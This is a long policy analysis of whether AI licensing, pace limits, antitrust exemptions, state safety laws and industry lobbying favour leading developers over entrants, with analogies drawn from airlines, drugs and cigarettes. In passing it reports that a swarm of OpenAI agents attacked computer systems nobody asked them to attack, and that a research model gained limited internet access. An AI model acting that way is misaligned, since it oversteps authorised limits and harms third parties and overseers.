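| Claude Fable 5 | No foreign users, so Anthropic withdrew it | 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | 14 days until officials cleared the first group of organisations |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved companies at first | 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July, after a month of government previews |

These delays fell on the two leaders, so at first they worked against entrenchment. The delays were short mostly because both companies could send senior people to meet cabinet members and keep engineers in the capital. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI had also used 700,000 hours of chip time attacking its own model to find weaknesses. At the rent of $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, that would cost about $1.75 million. A well-funded entrant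 could pay that far more easily than it could get a meeting with the Commerce Secretary.

The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the delays "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, because AI companies are worth less if the government can hold up their best products. As with strong liability, investors' nervousness would hurt entrants more than the leaders.

### Who could read the rules

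The administration finished its voluntary framework at the start of August and decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended a briefing on 4 August (Fortune, 2026), so the process did not exclude small firms altogether. But Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

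Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people who had been briefed, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, which helps entrants that publish their weights and gives others a reason to do the same, although an open model with the same abilities is harder to recall. A startup with a closed model is worse off because it cannot design the model to meet a standard that is not clearly defined. It may ask the government to clarify, but the government does not have to answer.

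The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family had invested release its own, but gives no evidence that this has happened. The think tank would let the government restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

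The leading companies disliked the arrangement too. One executive called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime", and others feared that lobbying for clearer rules would invite retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic wants statutory rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

In early December the largest developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) also agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. That could add to the pressure on exempt developers to buy audits too.

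### Airlines: a licence that kept newcomers out

The critics' favourite example of a licensing agency is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler also used. Stephen Breyer, who later wrote the lead opinion in *Randall v. Sorrell*, worked on a Senate inquiry into the board in the 1970s. His book *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982) records that between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies to enter the scheduled domestic industry and granted none. After the Second World War it licensed smaller carriers to serve minor towns and feed the trunk lines, but it admitted no new airlines to that top tier.

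This was largely because a newcomer had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and the existing airlines could argue at the hearing that it would take their passengers. A safe, well-financed applicant could therefore be refused because the market already had enough airlines.

Airlines that flew within a single state did not need the board's permission, so their fares give a rough comparison. The legal scholar Michael Levine found in 1965 that the fare between Los Angeles and San Francisco was less than half the fare between Boston and Washington, a federally regulated route of similar length. California's good weather and heavy traffic explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

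Congress phased out the board's control of entry after 1978, and dozens of new airlines started. Many failed or merged within ten years. Southwest, which had begun by flying only within Texas, eventually became one of the largest airlines in the country.

Those newcomers all still needed a safety certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that Amodei wants to copy. The airline evidence is therefore strong against licences that depend on whether the market needs another competitor, but much weaker against safety licences. The FAA also certifies aircraft designs, and an AI model is more like an aircraft design than an airline. Two companies make nearly all the world's large passenger jets. The main reason is probably the cost of developing an aircraft, which certification increases.

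### Drugs and medical devices

Drug approval is closer to what AI developers might face, because the regulator judges the product's safety. Until 1962 a company could sell a new drug in the United States if the FDA did not object within a set time. Congress then turned this waiting period into a licence by requiring the FDA's approval, and made companies prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe. The number of new drugs fell by more than half over the following decade. It also fell in Britain, which had not yet required proof that drugs worked, so the American law cannot explain the whole decline.

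In *Regulation and Firm Size*, the economist L. G. Thomas (1990) compared how large and small drug companies fared under the new rules. The small companies' research became far less productive. The large companies suffered only moderately, and the extra sales they gained from weaker competition more than made up for their losses. Stigler's theory predicts this result. The study measured the combined effect of the approval process and the requirement to prove effectiveness, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from having to wait for permission.

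A regulator can favour incumbents even when it isn't acting on their behalf. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, found that the FDA tends to approve the first drugs for a disease faster than later ones. One reason is that patients press hardest for approval when they have no treatment. The equivalent for AI would be an agency that quickly approved the first model with some valuable ability, then took longer to approve a startup's cheaper version.

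Medical devices show the opposite pattern. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first high-risk device of each kind spent about seven months, or 34 per cent, longer in review than the devices that followed. The novelty of the technology explained little of this delay. Reviews became much shorter once the FDA published guidelines on the evidence it wanted. Small companies were less likely to go first, which fits the idea that they could not afford the longer wait.

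If AI reviews followed this pattern, the leading developers would bear the cost of teaching officials how to test a new kind of model, and entrants would benefit from the resulting guidelines. Entrants do not get this benefit when the framework is unpublished.

Parker Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied the effects of the FDA moving some types of medical device into a category with lighter rules. Compared with other devices, these types attracted more new companies and more innovation, especially from small and inexperienced firms, and the procedures that used them became cheaper. Serious injuries did not measurably increase. Rogers suggests that fear of lawsuits replaced some of the regulator's discipline, which supports Teachout's case for liability. But the FDA chose devices it already considered less risky, so the result may not hold for the most dangerous products.

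Approval can also help a newcomer by giving buyers a reason to trust its product. A hospital has little reason to trust an unknown manufacturer, but it may buy a device that has passed a demanding trial. Matthew Grennan and Robert Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared heart stents in Europe, where they reached patients sooner, with those in the United States, which required more clinical testing first. Doctors learned a good deal from the American trials, and Grennan and Town estimated that the American rules came close to the best balance between information and delay, while Europe would have gained from more testing. They measured the benefit to patients and the market as a whole, so their study shows that certification is valuable but not that entrants gained a larger share of sales. AI buyers can try a model themselves within minutes, so an official's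 judgement would be less useful to them on ordinary quality than on hidden dangers, which they can't easily test for.

### When a licence becomes a gate

A licence can become a barrier that careful entrants cannot get past when it has any of four features.

The most obvious way for licensing to protect the leading developers is a fixed number of permits. None of the AI proposals includes one, but a shortage of reviewers could have the same effect. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that CAISI's budget is $15 million a year and that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thinks it needs $84 million. If an agency could finish two reviews a month and developers submitted three, the queue would hold twelve models after a year, and a new applicant would wait six months. If the agency took models in order of national importance, it would put startups behind the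 leading developers.

Another is a rival's right to object. In February 1968 Texas gave Southwest permission to fly, and three competing airlines went to court the next day. Southwest won, but its first flight did not leave until June 1971. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 took effect faster, without any hearing. Competitors are often best able to spot a dangerous flaw, so regulators need to hear from them. Regulators could limit abuse by requiring complainants to show that a flaw gives users something they cannot get elsewhere. Anthropic disputed that this was true of the Fable 5 flaw.

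Open-ended review most harms companies that depend on investors' money. The June order limits the government's early access to 30 days but sets no deadline for a decision, and the directive to Anthropic had no end date. Since 1992 the FDA has worked to target dates that drug companies' fees help it meet, and its reviews have become much faster. But Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before the deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, a finding that the FDA disputed. Toner has the same worry about rushed tests. If models were released automatically at the deadline, a developer could also withhold information until then, so the countdown would have to pause until the developer supplied it.

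Finally, a standard may describe what the leaders already do. A rule that required a round-the-clock monitoring team and hundreds of thousands of hours of self-testing would suit OpenAI and Anthropic and keep out a smaller firm whose model was equally safe. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to find and use. Although incumbents are writing the scale, its first criterion would favour an entrant whose model is behind the frontier. Breaking into that model adds little to what attackers can already get, so the same flaw would count for less there than in a leader's model.

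## Limits on the pace of development and antitrust exemptions

Unlike a licence, which controls whether a developer may release a model it has built, a pace limit controls how soon the developer may build its next model or how large that model may be. It resembles a cap on campaign spending. Spending caps helped challengers in Brazil because they constrained sitting mayors first. Whether a pace limit would similarly help AI entrants depends on which developers it binds and at what level, and the proposals of autumn 2026 leave both partly undecided.

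### What the developers proposed

Two things persuaded Amodei to publish *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. Since the summer, AI systems had been doing much more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

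Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, and most of the dispute since has been about that.

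Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thought their competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

The sequel of 30 November added figures, including a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*). Because the wait restricts research, the company could presumably keep selling the model in the meantime. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. It has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO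 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed no waiting period in *People Must Remain in Control of the Future*, an essay published the same day. Their limit on how far AI may outgrow human ability would change over time. A developer whose model reached a threshold would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough before going further. This could favour the company with the largest safety staff, which would probably finish its proof first.

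Some people who fear AI more than Amodei does think the waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would bring AI to a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. The proposed legal minimum would add about a year, and the maximum about a year and a half. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter.

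### A tenfold gap under different limits

Suppose a leader has trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, a follower has reached 10²⁶, and each can increase its largest training run fourfold every year. The follower is about 20 months behind, because a tenfold increase takes log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.66 years.

During a 90-day pause that binds only the leader, the follower's training runs grow by a factor of 4^(90/365), or about 1.4, while the leader's stay the same size.

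| Limit | Compute gap |
| --- | --- |
| None | Stays tenfold |
| 90-day pause for the leader only | Falls to about sevenfold |
| 90-day pause for both | Stays tenfold |
| Cap at 10²⁷ FLOP | Disappears after about 20 months |
| Cap at 10²⁶ FLOP on new runs only | Stays tenfold while the cap lasts |

A cap at the leader's level stops the leader while the follower keeps growing, but a cap at the follower's level stops both and leaves the leader with a model that nobody else may build. The lower cap resembles a spending limit too low for a challenger to overcome the incumbent's head start.

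The lead under the lower cap might still disappear over time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, as assumed earlier, a new 10²⁶ model would match the leader's old one after about 3.3 years. But the leader could train its new models on the old one's output, and the follower might have no right to do so. A legislature that wanted a low cap without entrenching the leader would also have to restrict the use of existing models, which would be much harder politically because those models have paying customers.

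The cap at 10²⁷ would also help an entrant that has yet to train anything, because the largest permitted run would get cheaper over time. A run of that size costs about $700 million at the rent assumed earlier. If compute gets 30 per cent cheaper each year, it would cost about $210 million after 3.3 years. Without a cap, the leader's runs would by then have grown a hundredfold and would cost about $21 billion. A well-funded startup could raise $210 million but not $21 billion, although the leader could still spend what it saved under the cap elsewhere.

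Pauses are weaker than they look in the table. A leader that paused for 90 days once a year would take nearly seven years to lose a tenfold lead. It could also keep buying chips during the pause and make its next run larger, which might cancel the whole effect. Amodei's wait would let training continue and only keep the newest model out of the research that prepares the next run, so the loss depends on how much of that research AI now does.

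### Who counts as the leader

Anthropic's voluntary wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". A law with the same wording would not restrict followers, because their models don't advance the frontier. Amodei said in August that a pace limit should not restrict followers.

The wording would reward a leading company for finishing second, or for understating what its model can do. Suppose company A finishes a record-breaking model on 1 January and has to wait until April to use it in research. Company B finishes an equally good model on 1 February. Because B's model doesn't break the record, B can use it at once, two months before A. This would also make the ranking of the leaders less stable. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by applying the wait to every model above a fixed level, but then followers that reached that level would have to wait too.

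A pause could help Chinese developers catch up, which Amodei doesn't want. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, that foreign models are now only four to six months behind American ones. A 90-day American pause could use up at least half of that lead. The pause is therefore easier to defend alongside export controls on chips, which Amodei also supports, or an agreement with China.

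### An agreement is different from a law

If Congress made every frontier developer wait 90 days, the companies would be obeying a statute and antitrust law would hardly matter. They may also lobby for the statute together, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that American railways could campaign jointly for laws that would hurt truckers. Companies need an antitrust exemption only if they want to agree on the wait among themselves.

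A private agreement protects outsiders much less than a law does. Legislators decide in public whom a law binds, and voters can replace them. The parties to an agreement choose who joins, how long it lasts and when it starts, and they might begin a pause when it suits them, for instance while they are all short of chips.

An agreement that binds only the leaders would still help followers, for the same reason as the leader-only pause in the table. Firms outside a cartel usually gain when its members hold back. So the leaders have reason to sign only if they expect nobody to catch up in the meantime, fear the technology enough to accept the loss, or can hold outsiders back too. Only the last of these threatens entry. Cloud companies that also develop AI could agree not to rent chips to developers who ignore the pause, or the parties could ask Congress to impose their terms on everyone. In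 the September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would win time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic can keep its whole advantage only if its rivals slow down as much as it does.

In 1969 American cigarette companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertisements itself, from January 1971. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) found that the industry became less competitive afterwards. The ban applied equally to every company, but established brands kept the recognition they had gained from earlier advertising. A public limit can thus entrench incumbents without any agreement among them, though it may still be worth having for public health. The study covers only one industry, and warnings about smoking were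 also changing the market at the time.

### The exemption in Congress

Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill in June 2026, three months before Amodei's first essay. On 23 July, he and three colleagues from both parties introduced a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill.

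The July bill would protect companies that share information and help one another against defined security risks, such as theft by a foreign adversary, biological weapons, or AI that escapes human control. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks. AI that improves itself counts as a risk if it could lead to one of the others, so an agreement like Amodei's would probably qualify. If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for no substantial purpose other than addressing these risks.

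The sponsors describe the bill as narrow. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) states that it explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation and boycotts. But in the bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), that prohibition covers only the clause on sharing information, not the one on coordinated delays. An agreement to delay that also fixed prices would still fail the test of purpose. A boycott is harder to rule out, because companies could argue that refusing chips to a careless developer served only safety.

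The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before a joint delay, but they would not need its approval or have to set an end date. The department would have to keep the notice secret. An entrant could still sue over conduct outside the exemption, but it might never learn that its competitors had an agreement.

The bill also gives the government less power to intervene than Latta's earlier text did. Under the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), companies would have notified both the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission, and either could have gone to court over conduct that was "unreasonably" anticompetitive. The July bill leaves out the commission. If companies prove their good faith and purpose, harm to competition is no longer enough for the attorney general to stop them, who must instead show that the delay would probably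 increase the security risks overall.

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies went further than either text and asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" comes from investors, who call a business's protection from competitors a moat. Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chair, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking new regulations and an exemption together. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion and named no company.

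Ferguson's suspicion makes most sense when the leaders ask for both an antitrust exemption and regulation. With only the exemption, they could agree to slow down, but followers would catch up. Regulation alone would leave the leaders competing with one another. With both, the leaders could be restrained by their agreement and everyone else by law. But a legal limit on pace that applied only to the leaders would make their agreement unnecessary, so someone who wanted only safety would do better to ask for that law without the exemption.

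### The case for legal cover

Supporters of the exemption answer that Congress may take years to pass such a law and that companies already avoid useful cooperation. Courts can treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal without asking whether it did any harm. Even if a court weighs the benefits, safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition among engineers would endanger the public. A promise of leniency from the government would not remove the risk, because private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses.

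Just Security's article gives examples of cooperation that the law may be preventing. Several companies might want to give the government more than 30 days with an unreleased model, but each would lose customers if it did so alone. Limiting a model's first users to trusted partners can delay distillation, but not if a rival's equally good model is open to everyone. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and have not discussed how to counter it. In 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that companies could share information about cyber threats, but companies remained nervous until Congress protected such sharing by law the following year. The article's writers are advocates for the proposal, having developed an early version of it and advised the July bill's sponsors.

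Supporters of the bill also point out that it would protect small developers. No startup belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and a small company can less easily afford lawyers to tell it which conversations are legally safe. This protection would help small developers share information about attacks. It matters less for coordinated delays, since an agreement between two startups to slow down would do little for safety.

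Antitrust law may already allow more coordination than the companies fear. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports Sacks' argument that worried companies can simply slow down. He is right about single companies and short periods, as Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show. But these cases don't show that a company would stop alone for six months, and the exemption matters for slowdowns of that kind.

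An exemption limited to sharing information about threats would cover most of the examples without affecting the pace of development. For the rest, a public rule, such as a fixed period of government access, would apply equally to all the leading developers.

### Prices, entry and safety

A joint delay would raise what customers pay if it covered releases as well as research. Suppose two leaders each sell $1 billion of access to their best model every month, and a new generation halves the price of the old one. Postponing both new models by three months would cost customers up to $3 billion, on the generous assumption that they would have bought the same amount at the lower price. The companies would keep most of that as extra profit and would also put off the cost of their next training runs. This is the usual reason to distrust such agreements, and it applies even if they harm no entrant.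 Amodei's wait would cost customers less because it leaves the finished model on sale, although later models would arrive more slowly.

A cap's effect on entry depends mostly on whether followers are free to continue, as in the example, but also on investors. They might be more willing to fund a company that is trying to catch a stopped leader, but an entrant that plans only to reach the frontier would have to stop there too. A cap with no published date or condition for lifting it would deter investors most.

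Limits on the pace of development can bring safety and market entry into conflict. If a pause lets three more companies reach the frontier, it gives safety researchers more time but also adds three developers to supervise, each with a reason to hurry once the pause ends. This is an argument for giving newcomers the same evaluators and security rules as the leaders when they reach the frontier.

Cooperation in the name of safety can also make a product less safe. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay the equipment, because no company wanted a rival to install it first. The carmakers settled that year without admitting the charge. Competing AI developers may likewise try to outdo one another on safety, which Amodei calls a race to the top. An agreement on common standards should therefore set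 a minimum and leave each company free to do more.

### Did the 2026 pauses change the ranking?

Three slowdowns in 2026 give some evidence of what a pause does. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January.

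If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, it forgoes about 4 per cent growth during an 11-day stop and about 17 per cent during a six-week stop. Outsiders' estimates of training compute are too rough to reveal differences of that size. Time is a better measure of a stop's effect. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead, and a rival could plausibly move ahead.

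Finding out whether one did requires several kinds of evidence:

- The companies' training schedules from before each pause, so that observers can compare planned dates with actual ones. Outside evaluators working inside a company could check that nobody rewrote them afterwards.
- Records of what the chips did in the meantime. If Anthropic's went straight to serving customers or to smaller experiments, the delay cost it less than six weeks of progress.
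- The number of months by which each developer trails the best model, on tests that stay the same before and after.
- The dates and results of rivals' releases. A change of leader counts for little if the rival was about to overtake anyway.

The companies chose when to pause. A developer is more likely to delay when it has a comfortable lead or when a new data centre is late, just as incumbents in elections spend more when they are in trouble. An unchanged ranking of developers after a voluntary pause would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of a compulsory one. A law that applied only above a fixed level of AI capability would allow a better test, because researchers could compare developers just above and just below that level, though there would be very few of them.

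Followers were already catching up before the pauses. Just Security cites estimates by Britain's AI Security Institute that open-weight models trailed closed ones on hacking ability by six to ten months in 2025 and by four to seven months in mid-2026. A smaller gap in 2027 would be evidence that the pauses helped followers catch up only if the gap shrank faster than it did before them.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on 30 November, according to a Reuters report cited in Michael Parekh's newsletter. If investors had expected the delay and the proposed law to make Anthropic lose its position, the shares should have fallen. But they had dropped below their issue price the week before and may have been recovering. One morning's trading also cannot show whether investors hoped for protection or were relieved that the company was being careful.

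## Who shapes the rules

American state legislators who passed contribution limits seem to have lost less from them than legislators elected later, and critics expect the leading AI developers to gain a similar advantage from the safety laws they lobby for. If the critics are right, lobbying should have shifted costs from the leaders to entrants between successive drafts of those laws. In California and New York, lobbying mostly cut costs for everyone, and the changes to who is covered helped entrants most.

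### SB 1047: the leaders mostly opposed it

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have imposed heavier requirements than any of the state laws that followed. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), which also reviews SB 1047, a developer would have needed safety protocols before training, the ability to shut the whole system down, and an outside auditor. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the developer's spending on compute to train it, and 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

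Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI raised objections to this bill or opposed it outright. A company that wanted regulation as a barrier to entry should have liked it, since any entrant training a frontier model would have had to comply with all of it. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Google warned California would become one of the least favourable places in the world to develop AI. Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, argued that developers would stop publishing open models if the law held them responsible for what other people did with the code.

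OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that it supported some of the bill's aims, but that the federal government should handle risks such as biological weapons and that the bill might drive companies out of the state. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI's preference for federal rules was not new, since Sam Altman had asked Congress for a federal licensing agency the year before. Congress was not close to passing any such rules, so this preference was unlikely to subject OpenAI to regulation soon.

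Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. One condition was that they drop the planned Frontier Models Division, which would have reviewed developers' certifications and accredited auditors. Stigler's theory predicts that an industry will want a regulator it can influence, but in 2024 the leading developers were trying to avoid a new regulator in California.

Startups and their investors joined the large companies in opposing the bill. The startup incubator Y Combinator circulated a protest letter signed by more than 130 founders, the startup group Engine (2024) wrote to oppose the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. Supporters correctly answered that the $100 million threshold excluded nearly all startups. But many startups shared Meta's interest because they build on free open models and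 would have suffered if Meta had stopped publishing them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models. That limit protected entrants, but he argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. The veto helped every developer that planned to spend more than $100 million on a model, and it saved the leaders the most money. The first penalty for a $700 million training run could have been $70 million. The law that replaced the bill caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

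### How the later bills changed

SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, started out lighter than his first bill, and legislators then lightened it further. The committee lists about a dozen changes they made "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the most important of these with the changes in New York and the audit that Illinois kept.

| Bill | Change | Effect on leaders | Effect on entrants |
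| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Revenue line raised from $100 million to $500 million | None, since they earn far more | Frees those between the two figures from the heaviest duties |
| SB 53 | Audits from 2030 dropped | Small saving, and no outside check | Saving only for those that pass $500 million |
| SB 53 | Maximum penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million | Small saving | Larger saving relative to size, once covered |
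| SB 53 | Models below 10²⁶ FLOP excluded | Frees their mid-sized models | Little |
| SB 53 | Risk assessments of internal models go to the state, not the public | Keeps unreleased work from rivals | Less to learn from |
| SB 53 | Attorney general can no longer adjust who is covered | No official can widen the law | The same, but no official can raise the lines either |
| RAISE | Audit duty dropped | As in California | As in California |
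| RAISE | Test based on spending replaced by compute and revenue | Little | Lighter duties for those that spend heavily and sell little |
| SB 315 | Audit duty kept | Small cost | Cost only after revenue passes $500 million |

The higher revenue threshold is hard to reconcile with the critics' account, because the leading developers gain nothing from exempting companies between the old threshold and the new one. The illustrative compliance cost of $2 million a year would take five times as large a share of revenue from a company at the old threshold as from one at the new threshold.

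Dropping the audit mainly served the leading developers, who saved a trivial amount of money but avoided having an outsider read their internal documents. Weakening a safety law for that reason may well count as capture in Wei and colleagues' sense, but it does not keep entrants out, because a weaker law is easier for them to obey. Illinois lawmakers kept the audit in a bill otherwise modelled on California's, so the industry does not always win this argument.

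Anthropic was the only leading developer on the committee's list of supporters and opponents. Trade groups represented the others. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon) jointly objected to the $500 million threshold. They wanted SB 53 to "focus on model risk, not developer size", and pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model while still small. Taken literally, their request would have put the full duties on any startup that trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes it the nearest thing in the record to a request for a barrier to entry.

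There are two innocent explanations. The argument is correct on safety grounds, and the expert group that Newsom appointed after his veto had also warned against thresholds based on the developer. The groups may also have wanted the bill to fail, and a bill that covers more companies draws more opposition. Either way, legislators kept the exemption.

Newsday reports that Leading the Future, an industry-funded political group, opposed New York Assemblymember Alex Bores's original RAISE proposal but accepted the modified version that became law. The group then spent millions trying to keep Bores out of Congress.

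### Money on both sides

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. In 2023 Andreessen had accused AI chief executives of using safety rules to build a cartel, but by 2026 he and Brockman were funding the same campaign against state safety rules.

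The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network, and that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The gift can still help campaigns indirectly, because paying for the group's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

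The two networks are closer on policy than their fight suggests. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both support some guardrails and disagree most over whether federal law should override state law. A single national standard would make compliance cheaper for both entrants and leaders, so an entrant's view of Leading the Future would depend mostly on how strict that standard was.

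Published totals vary with what they count:

- AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).
- AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, by a count that Stan cites. Some of the industry's money went elsewhere, for example to a candidate for governor of Florida.
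- Leading the Future and its affiliates announced in April that they had raised more than $140 million, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports. In June, Michigan Public put the network's own total at more than $75 million.
- The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge's analysis of federal filings. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42 per cent, went on one candidate.

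That candidate was Bores, who ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in Manhattan on 23 June. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million from groups that favour AI safety rules, including Public First Action, and $8 million against Bores from Leading the Future. Rogelberg's total is higher than Sledge's because it includes more groups. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher told the AI companies that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

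The result did little for either side's policy, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, saying that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him. Bores may well have gained from the publicity, but most little-known candidates rise in the polls during a campaign, and Public First was also spending millions to help him.

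Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group that opposed SB 53, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to write a safety bill. This would be the most effective kind of influence. It would also be the hardest to measure, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no drafts to compare. There is some evidence that the signal failed. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

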